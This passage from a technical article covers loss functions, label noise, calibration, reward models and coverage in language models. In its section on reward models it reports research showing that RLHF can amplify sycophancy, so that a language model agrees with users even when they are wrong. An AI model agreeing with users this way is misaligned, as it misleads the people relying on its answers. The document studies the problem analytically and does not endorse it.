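As r approaches 0 this becomes log loss, and at r = 1 it is absolute error. The slope with respect to the label's score is −qʳ(1 − q), so r decides how much attention the model pays to labels it finds improbable:

| Probability given to the recorded label | Log loss | r = 0.7 | Absolute error |
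|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.99 | −0.039 | −0.0099 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.18 | −0.090 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

Generalised cross-entropy isn't proper either. The prediction that minimises its expected loss is proportional to ηₖ raised to the power 1/(1 − r), so with r = 0.7 the blurred photograph's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.91, 0.09 and 0.002. The model ranks the classes correctly but is much too confident.

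With two classes, the only convex symmetric loss is the unhinged loss, 1 − m, which van Rooyen and colleagues proposed in 2015 as an answer to Long and Servedio's theorem. It is a hinge loss that keeps falling below zero as the margin grows, so training needs a limit on the size of the weights. The best weights of a given size point in the same direction as the average of label times input. Randomly flipping labels multiplies this average by 1 − 2α but doesn't change its direction, so the classifier stays the same. This classifier makes no errors on the three points in the table above.

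Long and Servedio replied that a classifier can be unaffected by noise and still be bad. They put a quarter of the cases at (1, 0), a quarter very close to (0, 1) and half at a point such as (0.05, −0.1), all with the label +. A linear rule can classify all of them correctly, but the average input is about (0.29, 0.20), and its dot product with the third point is slightly negative. The unhinged loss therefore gives an error rate of 50% even when every label is right, and flipping labels doesn't raise it. This is a worst case, and they mention that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

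A weaker condition than symmetry is often enough. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives one based on the ratio of a loss's steepest slope to its shallowest, as a function of q. If this ratio is at most the probability of the right label divided by that of the most common wrong one, the best prediction puts all its probability on the right class. With ten classes and 80% of labels wrong at random, the right label has a probability of 0.2 and each wrong one 0.089, so the ratio can be as high as 2.25. For log loss the ratio is infinite, because the slope of −ln q grows without bound as q approaches zero. For −ln(q + a) it is (1 + a)/a, so any a of at least 0.8 meets the condition in this example.

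### Accuracy on mislabelled photographs

Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared many of these losses on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They changed some of the training labels and measured accuracy on test photographs with the right labels. "Random" errors are equally likely to go to any wrong class, and "similar" errors mostly go to classes that look alike. The last row is their own combination of absolute error with a version of the unhinged loss for several classes:

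| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% random | CIFAR-10, 40% similar | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 93.5% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 47.8% |
| Generalised cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 75.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% |
| Absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 58.7% | 16.7% | 7.3% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 76.6% | 74.7% | 59.9% |
| Combination | 92.6% | 88.2% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 65.9% |

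With clean labels, log loss was the best or nearly the best. With 40% of labels randomly wrong, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 24 points, while the combination's fell by only 4. Networks trained with absolute error were robust to random errors on CIFAR-10 but hardly learned CIFAR-100. When the wrong labels came from similar classes, log loss was within two points of the best loss in the table.

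With unlimited data, the theory of log loss predicts no drop in accuracy from random errors. Each photograph's right label would still have a probability of 0.6, against 0.044 for each wrong one, so the best prediction would name the right class every time. The networks lose accuracy because they memorise individual wrong labels. In some cases, robust losses only delay this. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, show that accuracy under generalised cross-entropy rises quickly at first and later stalls or falls as the network fits the wrong labels.

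Other training choices can matter as much as the loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained the same kind of network for the same number of passes through CIFAR-10, also with 40% random errors. Their accuracy was 58.5% with log loss, compared with 69.7% in the table, and 83.7% with generalised cross-entropy, compared with 74.3%. One difference is that Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned the weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, separately for each loss. They also found that changing the schedule of learning rates raised the unhinged loss's accuracy from 42.6% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 with 40% similar errors. With the original schedule, none of the losses they compared gave more than 45.5% accuracy in that setting.

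Small changes to log loss can raise accuracy substantially, though. In the experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, replacing −ln q with −ln(q + a) raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.5% to 87.3% with 40% random label errors, and from 19.0% to 63.8% with 80%. A weighted sum of two symmetric losses can also do better than either alone. *Joint Asymmetric Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with 40% random errors, accuracy was 82.0% for absolute error, 69.4% for log loss divided by its sum over all classes, and 85.9% for a weighted sum of the two.

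### Errors that depend on the input

Real annotators make more mistakes on some inputs than on others. Robust losses can still help if the right label remains the most common one at each input. Wang, Zhou and colleagues corrupted 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, with some photographs more likely to be mislabeled than others. Accuracy was 57.3% with log loss and 86.9% with their best loss. They also chose a set of human labels with especially many mistakes, on which accuracy was 62.0% with log loss and 81.4% with their best loss.

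No loss can help if annotators usually give the wrong label to some kind of input. Suppose doctors record an illness in 42% of patients with a certain pattern on their X-rays. Perhaps 42% of these patients are ill, or perhaps 70% are and the doctors miss 40% of them. The training data would be the same either way, so any loss would lead to the same model. A noise matrix helped earlier because the error rate was known and the same for every input. Here users would need a separate error rate for each kind of X-ray, which they can't estimate from the labels alone.

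Reward models for language models have this problem. A reward model is a network that gives each answer to a prompt a score r, and developers use it to train a language model to give better answers. The data are pairs of answers, with a label that says which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B))

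Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, so this is logistic regression on a difference of scores, and the loss is log loss.

Random label flips shrink the estimated score differences between answers. If people prefer A to B 90% of the time, the true difference is 2.20, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces the estimate to 1.05. Flips can also make the Bradley–Terry model itself wrong. Suppose people also prefer B to a third answer, C, 90% of the time. The true difference between A and C is then 4.39, and the flips reduce the estimate to 1.34. But the estimates for A over B and B over C add up to 2.09, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons.

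Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, cite estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Their corrected loss for a difference d is

−ln[(exp(d) + a)/(exp(d) + 1)], with a = α/(1 − α)

Apart from a constant, this is forward correction for labels flipped at rate α. The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe the true rate, so it treats α as a setting to tune. It also proves that setting α too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that everyone would prefer the same answer if there were no errors. If people really disagree, a high α treats the minority's opinion as a mistake. With α set to 0.2, for example, a real split of 80 to 20 teaches the model that the majority's answer is certain to be preferred.

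This may also be why estimates of the error rate vary so much. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6%, 39% and 48% of the labels are wrong in three human-labelled preference data sets. A rate of 48% would make the labels almost useless, so part of it is probably genuine disagreement. The paper notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and calls learning from such labels an open challenge. Random errors seem less serious. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), corrupting 25% of the labels at random reduced a reward model's average accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 80.4%.

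Errors in a consistent direction are worse, because the reward model learns them as if they were preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study annotators who favour answers that agree with the user, even when the user is wrong. If annotators prefer the agreeing answer to the correcting one 60% of the time, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. Training on the reward multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and a larger β gives reward more weight. A language model that agreed half the time before this training will agree 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10. The reward model has the lowest possible log loss in all three cases. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that this changed the language model's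 behaviour in every configuration they considered.

Even a small bias can have a large effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) discusses biases that come from raters' state when they judge, which raters working under the same conditions may share. It gives the example of a preference that shifts from 50% to 53%. By the same calculation, at β = 10 this shift would lead the language model to give the favoured answer 77% of the time. Collecting more labels from the same raters would only measure the bias more precisely.

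Fixing this problem requires information from outside the labels. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing answers, which requires knowing that agreement is the problem. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) instead changes the weights of the training pairs. Its reward model had learned to rely on surface cues that predicted the preferred answer in its training data. The method gets the information missing from the preference labels from a separate benchmark. It estimates how giving more weight to each pair would change the loss on parts of that benchmark, calculates which weights would produce the desired change, and retrains the model with them.

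### Changed inputs

Correctly labeled examples can still come from the wrong mix of inputs. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes between training and use but η(x) stays the same at each input. Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed in 2000 that ordinary maximum likelihood still gives the right answer under covariate shift if the model family is well specified. If the family is misspecified, which member comes closest to η depends on the mix of inputs, so each training example needs to be weighted by how common its input is in use divided by how common it is in training.

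The earlier drug example shows both cases. The model is q = σ(θx), and the dose x is 1 or 4. A laboratory gives 90% of its patients the low dose, but a hospital will give each dose to half of its patients. The weights are therefore 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for the low dose and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for the high dose. In the first column of numbers the model is right, with θ = 1. In the second, the true probability is 0.731 at both doses and the model is wrong:

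| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best value of θ for the hospital | 1 | 0.30 |
| Value the unweighted estimate approaches | 1 | 0.61 |
| Value the weighted estimate approaches | 1 | 0.30 |
| Variance without weights | 4.9/n | 5.3/n |
| Variance with weights | 13.3/n | 3.4/n |

If the model is right, the weights only make the estimate less precise, and the laboratory would need 2.7 times as many patients for the same accuracy. If the model is wrong, the weights lead to the best value for the hospital, but with a higher variance than the 0.72/n that a laboratory would get for the same estimate by giving each dose to half of its patients. Shimodaira therefore also considered weights between these and equal ones, which add some bias but lower the variance.

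Users have to estimate the weights, which they can do by training a second classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. If the two sets are equally large and this classifier gives an input a 0.8 probability of being new, the input's weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Weights can't correct for inputs that never occur in training, or for the drug working differently in the hospital's patients.

The theory suggests that weights should matter less for large networks, since a very flexible family is close to well specified. But with limited data, even a flexible network may be inaccurate on inputs that were rare in training, and weighting them more heavily often fails to fix this. Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton reported in 2019 that weights changed a network's predictions early in training, but the effect faded as training went on. A network that gives every training label a probability close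 to 1 has almost no loss on any example, so multiplying some losses by 5 makes little difference. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters preserved some of the effect. Collecting more labelled examples of the inputs that matter is more reliable, because it gives the network new information about them.

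## Whether the guarantees survive a perfect fit to the training data

Large networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Such a fit violates two of the assumptions behind the arguments for log loss: that some parameter setting minimises the training loss, and that there is enough data for a model that flexible. The predicted classes are often still good, but the probabilities usually aren't unless something stops the scores from growing.

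### Why no best parameters exist

Training data are separable if some model in the family labels all of them correctly. Suppose a linear classifier does so, which means every margin is positive. Each doubling of its weights doubles every margin and so lowers the log loss on every example. With repeated doubling the total loss approaches zero, but no finite weights make it zero, so there is no maximum-likelihood estimate.

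Growing scores can do a lot of harm on new cases. Suppose the first class has a true probability of 80% at some input, and the one training example there belonged to that class:

| Score | Predicted probability | Log loss on the training example | Expected log loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.223 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0067 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 2.00 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 0.000000002 | 4.00 |

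At a score of 10, the expected log loss is about 2.0 nats, four times the attainable 0.50. The predicted class is still the best choice at every score in the table, so a user who needs only the class is unaffected, but someone who bets on the probabilities would soon lose their money.

Training data can be separable even when the classes overlap. If a linear classifier has at least as many weights as there are examples, and the inputs are linearly independent, it can reproduce any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. Fewer weights are often enough. *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur and Candès, 2018) cites the result that, with coin-toss labels and normally distributed inputs, large data sets are almost always separable once there are more than half as many input variables as examples. Even fewer variables are needed if the inputs help to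 predict the labels.

### Where gradient descent goes instead

With no minimum to reach, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, but their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights of a linear classifier are

w(t) = ŵ ln t + a remainder that grows much more slowly

where ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, and it is also what a support vector machine finds on separable data. Log loss and hinge loss therefore lead to the same classifier here, although their best scores differ so much on noisy data.

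This happens because the slope of the log loss at a large margin m is about −exp(−m). An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 10. Once the model's weights have doubled, the margins are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of the model's weights. Giving an example five times the weight in the loss is like lowering its margin by only ln 5 ≈ 1.6, which fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that the effect of example weights fades during training.

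*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this result with linear regression, where gradient descent finds the smallest weights among the infinitely many that fit the data. In both cases the loss alone doesn't determine the solution, so a different training algorithm can reach a different one. In an example by Soudry and colleagues, Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, did not approach the maximum-margin classifier.

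The direction also settles very slowly. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the final direction typically falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, so halving it means squaring the number of steps, say from 1,000 to a million. The classifier can keep improving long after the training loss is negligible. Soudry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 without any penalty on its weights and observed the following:

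| Passes through the data | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The log loss on new photographs more than doubled while the error rate fell by more than a quarter. Both changes follow from growing weights, since each photograph that the network still misclassifies adds more to the loss as the scores increase. Soudry and colleagues advise developers to use the validation error to decide when to stop training, and say the rising loss doesn't mean that the model is getting worse. That is good advice for users who want the predicted class, but the model did get worse for those who use its probabilities. The theorem covers only linear classifiers and a few restricted kinds of network training,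 so the experiment illustrates it but doesn't test it.

### Many parameters without separation

Maximum likelihood can give poor probabilities even when the data are not separable. The efficiency theorem assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow. Sur and Candès studied well-specified logistic regression with independent, normally distributed inputs, where the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples. With 4,000 examples and 800 input variables, the estimated weights were on average about 1.5 times their true values. The estimates for irrelevant variables had a standard deviation of 4.75, compared with 2.66 calculated from the Fisher information.

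Their formulas also give the effect on predictions. If the true probability for a new input is 80%, the true score is 1.39. The fitted score has a mean of 2.08, which corresponds to a probability of 89%, and a standard deviation of about 2.1. About one fitted model in six would put the probability below 50% and predict the wrong class. With ten examples per variable, which many textbooks consider safe, the weights are still 17% too large.

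This bias can be corrected without knowing the true weights, because it depends on them only through the variance of the true scores. Sur and Candès estimate that variance from the subsample size at which the data become separable, which they find by fitting smaller and smaller subsamples. The correction relies on their assumptions about the inputs, although simulations with simple genetic data showed the same bias.

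### Stopping early

Gradient descent usually starts from small weights, so a developer can stop it before the weights grow too large. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyzed the effect of stopping early when there are more parameters than examples. Their inputs are normally distributed and the labels follow a logistic model, so the family is well specified. The labels are noisy enough that even the true parameters misclassify a substantial share of examples, yet the training data are separable.

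For every problem of this kind, if training stops at the right time, the excess log loss goes to zero as the number of examples n grows. The predicted probabilities then approach the true ones, and by the square-root bound the error rate approaches the lowest possible. If training never stops, the expected log loss goes to infinity, and the average squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities stays above a positive constant however large n is.

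Fitting the training data perfectly can also raise the error rate. Wu and colleagues consider problems where only a few directions in the inputs matter and the number of parameters is proportional to n ln n, where n is the number of training examples. With high probability, every linear classifier that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by √(ln n). At that rate, halving the excess error means raising n to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. The number of examples needed grows exponentially as the target error shrinks, but only polynomially with early stopping. If the true weights have a bounded length, early stopping needs about 16 times as many examples to halve the bound on the excess error, ignoring logarithmic factors.

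The main limit of the result is that it gives no way to find the stopping time. In the simplest version, training stops when the training loss falls to the value that the true parameters would give. Beyond that point, the model fits the training labels better than the true parameters do, which is a sign that it is fitting noise. But nobody knows the true parameters, so the theorem proves only that a good stopping time exists. Developers usually look for one by tracking the log loss on held-out examples.

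Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, extend the comparison to a misspecified model in which each class has normally distributed inputs and a fixed share of the labels is flipped at random. Under some conditions on the inputs, no method can improve on early stopping by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In one of their examples, the excess error of early stopping falls as n^(−2/3), where n is the number of training examples, so halving the error takes 2.8 times as many examples. For linear classifiers that fit every label, the excess error falls no faster than 1/ln n when the number of parameters is about n ln n. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring n. Misspecification does less harm here than in the earlier counterexamples because the linear classifier with the lowest log loss makes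 the same predictions as the best classifier. The stopping time again depends on an unknown quantity, the length of the best classifier's weight vector.

In *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved a similar guarantee for neural networks with one hidden layer. The networks' predictions approach the true probabilities on any data with bounded inputs, if the amount of data, the width and the training time grow together. They did not prove that training has to stop early, but they showed that, for a single input variable, a classifier can't reach the lowest possible error rate if it fits every noisy label and doesn't vary wildly between neighbouring examples.

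These results don't prove that a perfect fit always raises the error rate. Wu and colleagues cite several settings with many parameters where maximum-margin classifiers do well, and the CIFAR-10 network had its lowest error at the end of training. The lower bounds assume a constant amount of label noise, and CIFAR-10 has little, which may explain the difference. The evidence against training to convergence is much stronger for predicted probabilities than for predicted classes.

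### How to measure calibration

Users can't compare predictions with the true probabilities, but they can check calibration. A model is calibrated if the outcomes to which it gives a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a weaker property than the one in Wu and colleagues' theorem. If half of all patients are ill, a model that gives every patient a 50% probability of illness is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling ill patients from healthy ones.

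The usual measure is the expected calibration error. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) computes it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, the probability of the predicted class. The error is the average gap between a bin's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 80%, and another holds 40 with an average confidence of 65% and an accuracy of 60%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence, also shows whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

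Calibration error can jump when predictions barely change. Suppose half of all cases are certain to be positive and the rest are certain to be negative. A model that predicts a 50% chance of a positive for every case has no calibration error. If it instead predicts 49% for the positives and 51% for the negatives, the error is 0.51 when each prediction has its own bin. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the smooth calibration error. This is the largest average of (y − q)h(q), where y is the label, q is the prediction and h is any function between −1 and 1 that changes no faster than q does. In the example, it is about 0.005.

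### Overconfident networks and calibrated ones

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that newer, more accurate networks were not. On CIFAR-100, a small, older type of network had an average confidence that closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer network had an average confidence well above its accuracy. Calibration got worse with more layers, wider layers and weaker penalties on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown causes.

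Their explanation, as separability suggests, is that once a network labels almost all the training examples correctly, it can lower the training log loss further by becoming more confident. In one run on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the test log loss rose.

The 2017 finding doesn't hold for all later networks. Błasiok and colleagues cite *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) among the evidence that newer image classifiers are surprisingly well calibrated. They attribute the change to the amount of data. The older classifiers fitted small data sets perfectly, so lowering their training loss was very different from lowering their loss on new images. With massive data sets, the two goals are nearly the same.

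### Calibration and easy improvements to the loss

A strictly proper loss is lowest at the true probabilities, which are calibrated, but the best model in a restricted family may not be calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues show that logistic regression does not always give well-calibrated predictions, contrary to the user guide of the software library scikit-learn, which says that it does because it minimises log loss directly. In their counterexample, half the cases belong to class 0, with x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half to class 1, with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The best-fitting logistic curve has a slope of about 1.45, so at x = 0.9 it predicts class 1 with a probability of 79%, although both classes are equally likely everywhere between −1 and 1.

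Suppose a model predicts 70% for a group of cases of which 60% are positive. Replacing every 70% with 60% lowers the average log loss on these cases by 0.023 nats. Any miscalibrated model can be improved this way. Once a model is calibrated, each prediction is already the best one for the cases that receive it. So a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when applying a function to its predictions alone can't lower its expected loss. It may still be far from the best possible model, since better use of the inputs could lower the loss.

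Their main theorem is a version of this for approximate calibration. For log loss, consider adjustments that move each score by at most 4 and move similar scores by similar amounts. If the best such adjustment lowers the expected log loss by g nats, then

smooth calibration error ≤ √(g/2)

A possible gain of no more than 0.0002 nats therefore guarantees a smooth calibration error of at most 0.01. There is also a bound in the other direction, so a nearly calibrated model leaves little to gain from such adjustments. (That bound measures calibration in a slightly different way, using the scores.)

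Logistic regression fails in the example because its score must be a straight line in x, and the adjustment that would help is not. A deep network could make the adjustment with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that a well-trained network should already have made it, though they present this as a heuristic about training. The theorem also concerns the loss on new cases. If a network has memorised its training set, there may be no way left to reduce its loss on that set but still a lot of room to reduce its loss on new cases, as Guo and colleagues found.

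### Calibration over meanings

The same reasoning applies to language models. There is good evidence that models trained only to predict text give calibrated probabilities for the next token. But a user who asks for the capital of France wants to know how likely the answer is to be right, and next-token probabilities don't directly measure this, because the model can express the same answer in many ways.

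In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends to the meaning of a model's answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers amount to "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and the model is calibrated if the largest group is right on 70% of the questions with that confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the mathematics problems, after writing out its reasoning.

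Nearly all the base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a phrase or a sentence. More capable base models were no better calibrated. Many of the models trained to follow instructions were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. A comparison of versions of Mistral-7B suggests that the type of further training matters. A version trained on example answers with log loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but further training on preferences between answers made its calibration significantly worse.

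Written-out reasoning also harmed calibration on mathematics, and it made base models underconfident. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the rest give different wrong ones, the confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right. If this happened on every question, accuracy would be 100%.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain these results by extending the theorem about easy improvements. To correct its confidence in "Paris", a model has to change its probabilities from the first token on, so it must be able to predict how likely it is to give that answer before it starts. This is plausible for a direct answer but much less so for the result of a long calculation. To test the explanation, they trained small add-ons for five base models to predict each model's distribution of answers to school mathematics problems. Where the add-ons learned this well, the model tended to be well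 calibrated. Parts of the explanation remain unproved, and the experiments cover only four data sets.

Base language models are more consistently calibrated than image classifiers, and the reason may be when developers stop training. Developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, while developers of image classifiers watch the error rate and often keep training after the held-out log loss has started to rise.

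### What each remedy repairs

Early stopping and weight penalties both limit the scores during training, so they can improve the predicted classes as well as the probabilities. A common penalty adds λ/2 times the squared length of the weights to the loss. Wu and colleagues show that stopping after t steps of size η gives weights loosely similar to those from a penalty with λ = 1/(ηt). For any smooth convex loss and any stopping time, the two weight vectors differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor of at most 3.4.

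A penalty also gives separable data a finite solution. For a model with one weight w whose training examples all have a margin of w, the best weight is 3.4 with λ = 0.01 and 5.2 with λ = 0.001, which give probabilities of 97% and 99.5%. The confidence depends on λ, not on the true probability, so a developer has to choose λ with held-out data. The best λ for accuracy may not be the best for calibration. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty well beyond the point of highest accuracy.

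With two classes, label smoothing might replace targets of 1 and 0 by 0.95 and 0.05, much like the adjusted targets that Baum and Wilczek disliked in 1988. The best score for an example is then ln 19 ≈ 2.9 instead of infinity. This prevents extreme confidence, but it biases the predictions when data are plentiful. Where the true probability is 80%, the average target is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, the same as if 5% of the labels had been flipped at random. A flexible model with unlimited data would therefore predict 77%. A model that fits every training target would predict 95% for the labelled class, so smoothing limits its confidence but doesn't make it match the true probability.

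Temperature scaling corrects a network's probabilities after training. It multiplies all the scores by one positive number β, chosen to minimise the log loss on new labelled examples. If a network gives a score of 10 wherever the true probability is 80%, β = 0.139 lowers the score to 1.39 and the expected log loss from 2.0 to 0.50 nats. Minimising the log loss made the network overconfident during training, but it can correct the overconfidence here because only one parameter is being fitted and the network has not memorised the new labels. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea to a test of calibration that Cox proposed in 1958. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their data sets.

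Temperature scaling never changes the order of the classes, because β is positive, so it can't lower the error rate or remove the extra errors that Wu and colleagues proved for classifiers that fit every noisy label. It also can't separate cases that the network has given the same score. Suppose two equally common groups both have a score of 10, and the first class has a true probability of 80% in one and 99% in the other. The best β gives both groups 89.5%, which is calibrated over the two groups combined but wrong for each of them.

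More flexible adjustments, such as a separate multiplier for each class, can correct more, but they have more parameters to fit and can change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the scores that never changes the predicted class.

Temperature scaling can also fail in the same way as the original training. If the network makes no errors on the fresh examples, perhaps because there are too few of them, the log loss keeps falling as β grows, so no finite value is best. Scaling then makes an overconfident network even more confident. Mattei and Loureiro suggest limiting β to at most 1 so that scaling cannot raise the network's confidence.

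## Whether the guarantees carry over to language models

A language model writes a response one token at a time, and each step is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes. Developers use log loss in pretraining, where the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, and in supervised fine-tuning, where it continues with a smaller set of prompts and example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well, often follows. The arguments for log loss apply to each token, but users care about whole responses, and negligible errors in single tokens can add up to a large error over thousands of tokens.

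### From tokens to whole responses

Let x be a prompt and y a response of H tokens, y₁ to y_H. By the chain rule of probability, the model's probability for the whole response is

q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) × q(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × q(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

The log loss of a response is the sum of the log losses of its tokens, so minimising the total token loss is maximum likelihood for whole responses. We can treat each response as a single label, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then gives 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ classes for responses of 4,000 tokens.

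The KL divergence also adds up across tokens. A model with an excess log loss of 0.001 nats per token has an excess of 4 nats over 4,000 tokens. Since e⁴ ≈ 55, it typically gives a real response about 1/55 of its true probability. For whole responses, the square-root bound on the excess error rate is √(2 × 4) ≈ 2.8, or 280%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this growth with length can occur even in a well-specified family with one parameter. It constructs a family in which, for any method of choosing a member from n training responses, there is a data source that gives a KL divergence of at least H/(4n) with a probability of at least 25%, where H is the response length in tokens. With 1,000 training responses of 4,000 tokens, that bound is 1 nat. Rare prompts can cause this growth. If one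 prompt in n depends on something absent from the training data, the model may be wrong about every token of the response, and the loss on that prompt grows with H.

### Coverage

Chen and colleagues argue that average loss is the wrong measure if the user can generate several responses and check them. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest score, for example one that passes a set of software tests. This works if the model's probability of producing a good response isn't too small. A correct answer with probability 1/N turns up at least once in N attempts about 63% of the time.

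Their measure is the coverage profile. Let η(y | x) be the true probability of a response. For each N, the profile is

Cov_N = probability that η(y | x)/q(y | x) ≥ N

where y comes from the true distribution. It is the share of real responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of their true probability, so a lower value is better. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to do well, provided that the training text itself contains good responses often enough.

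A low KL divergence guarantees good coverage. Let X = ln(η/q), whose average is the KL divergence. The quantity X − 1 + exp(−X) is never negative, and its average is at most the KL divergence, because exp(−X) = q/η has an average of at most 1. For each uncovered response, X is at least ln N, so this quantity is at least ln N − 1 (for N above e). Therefore

Cov_N ≤ KL/(ln N − 1)

With a KL divergence of 4 nats, the bound is above 1, and therefore uninformative, until the number of attempts N exceeds about 148. To guarantee that the model covers 90% of responses, ln N must be 41, or about 6 × 10¹⁷ attempts. Doubling the length of the responses would roughly square that number.

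The bound is so weak because the same 4 nats can arise in very different ways:

| How the 4 nats arise | Uncovered at N = 100 | Uncovered at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every real response has 1/55 of its true probability | 0% | 0% |
| 40% of responses have 1/22,000 of their true probability, and the rest are exactly right | 40% | 40% |
| For 0.1% of responses the model loses 1 nat on each of 4,000 tokens, and the rest are exactly right | 0.1% | 0.1% |

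The main theorem shows that maximum likelihood tends to avoid the middle row. Let M(ε) be the number of models needed to approximate every member of the family so closely that no response's log-probability is off by more than ε. If the family is well specified and N is at least 8, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum-likelihood estimate satisfies, up to a constant factor and for any ε above zero,

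Cov_N ≤ (1/ln N) × [ln M(ε)/n + ε] + [ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n

where c is a fixed constant. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second counts only models that differ by a large factor, so it is small for many families. Neither term contains the length H directly. For a model that applies a softmax to a weighted sum of d fixed features at each step, the uncovered share is about d/n times some logarithms, and H appears only inside them.

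The proof relies on the steepness of log loss. Each training response that a model fails to cover lowers its log-likelihood, relative to the true distribution, by at least ln N. If the model failed to cover many responses, it could not make up for this on the others, so some other member of the family would have a higher likelihood. Coverage doesn't depend on how far the model's probabilities fall below 1/N of their true values, whereas a few extremely small probabilities can make the KL divergence huge. For example, an event with a probability of 0.1% has a 61% chance of not occurring in 500 training examples. If it doesn't occur, maximum likelihood gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite but leaves an uncovered share of only 0.1%.

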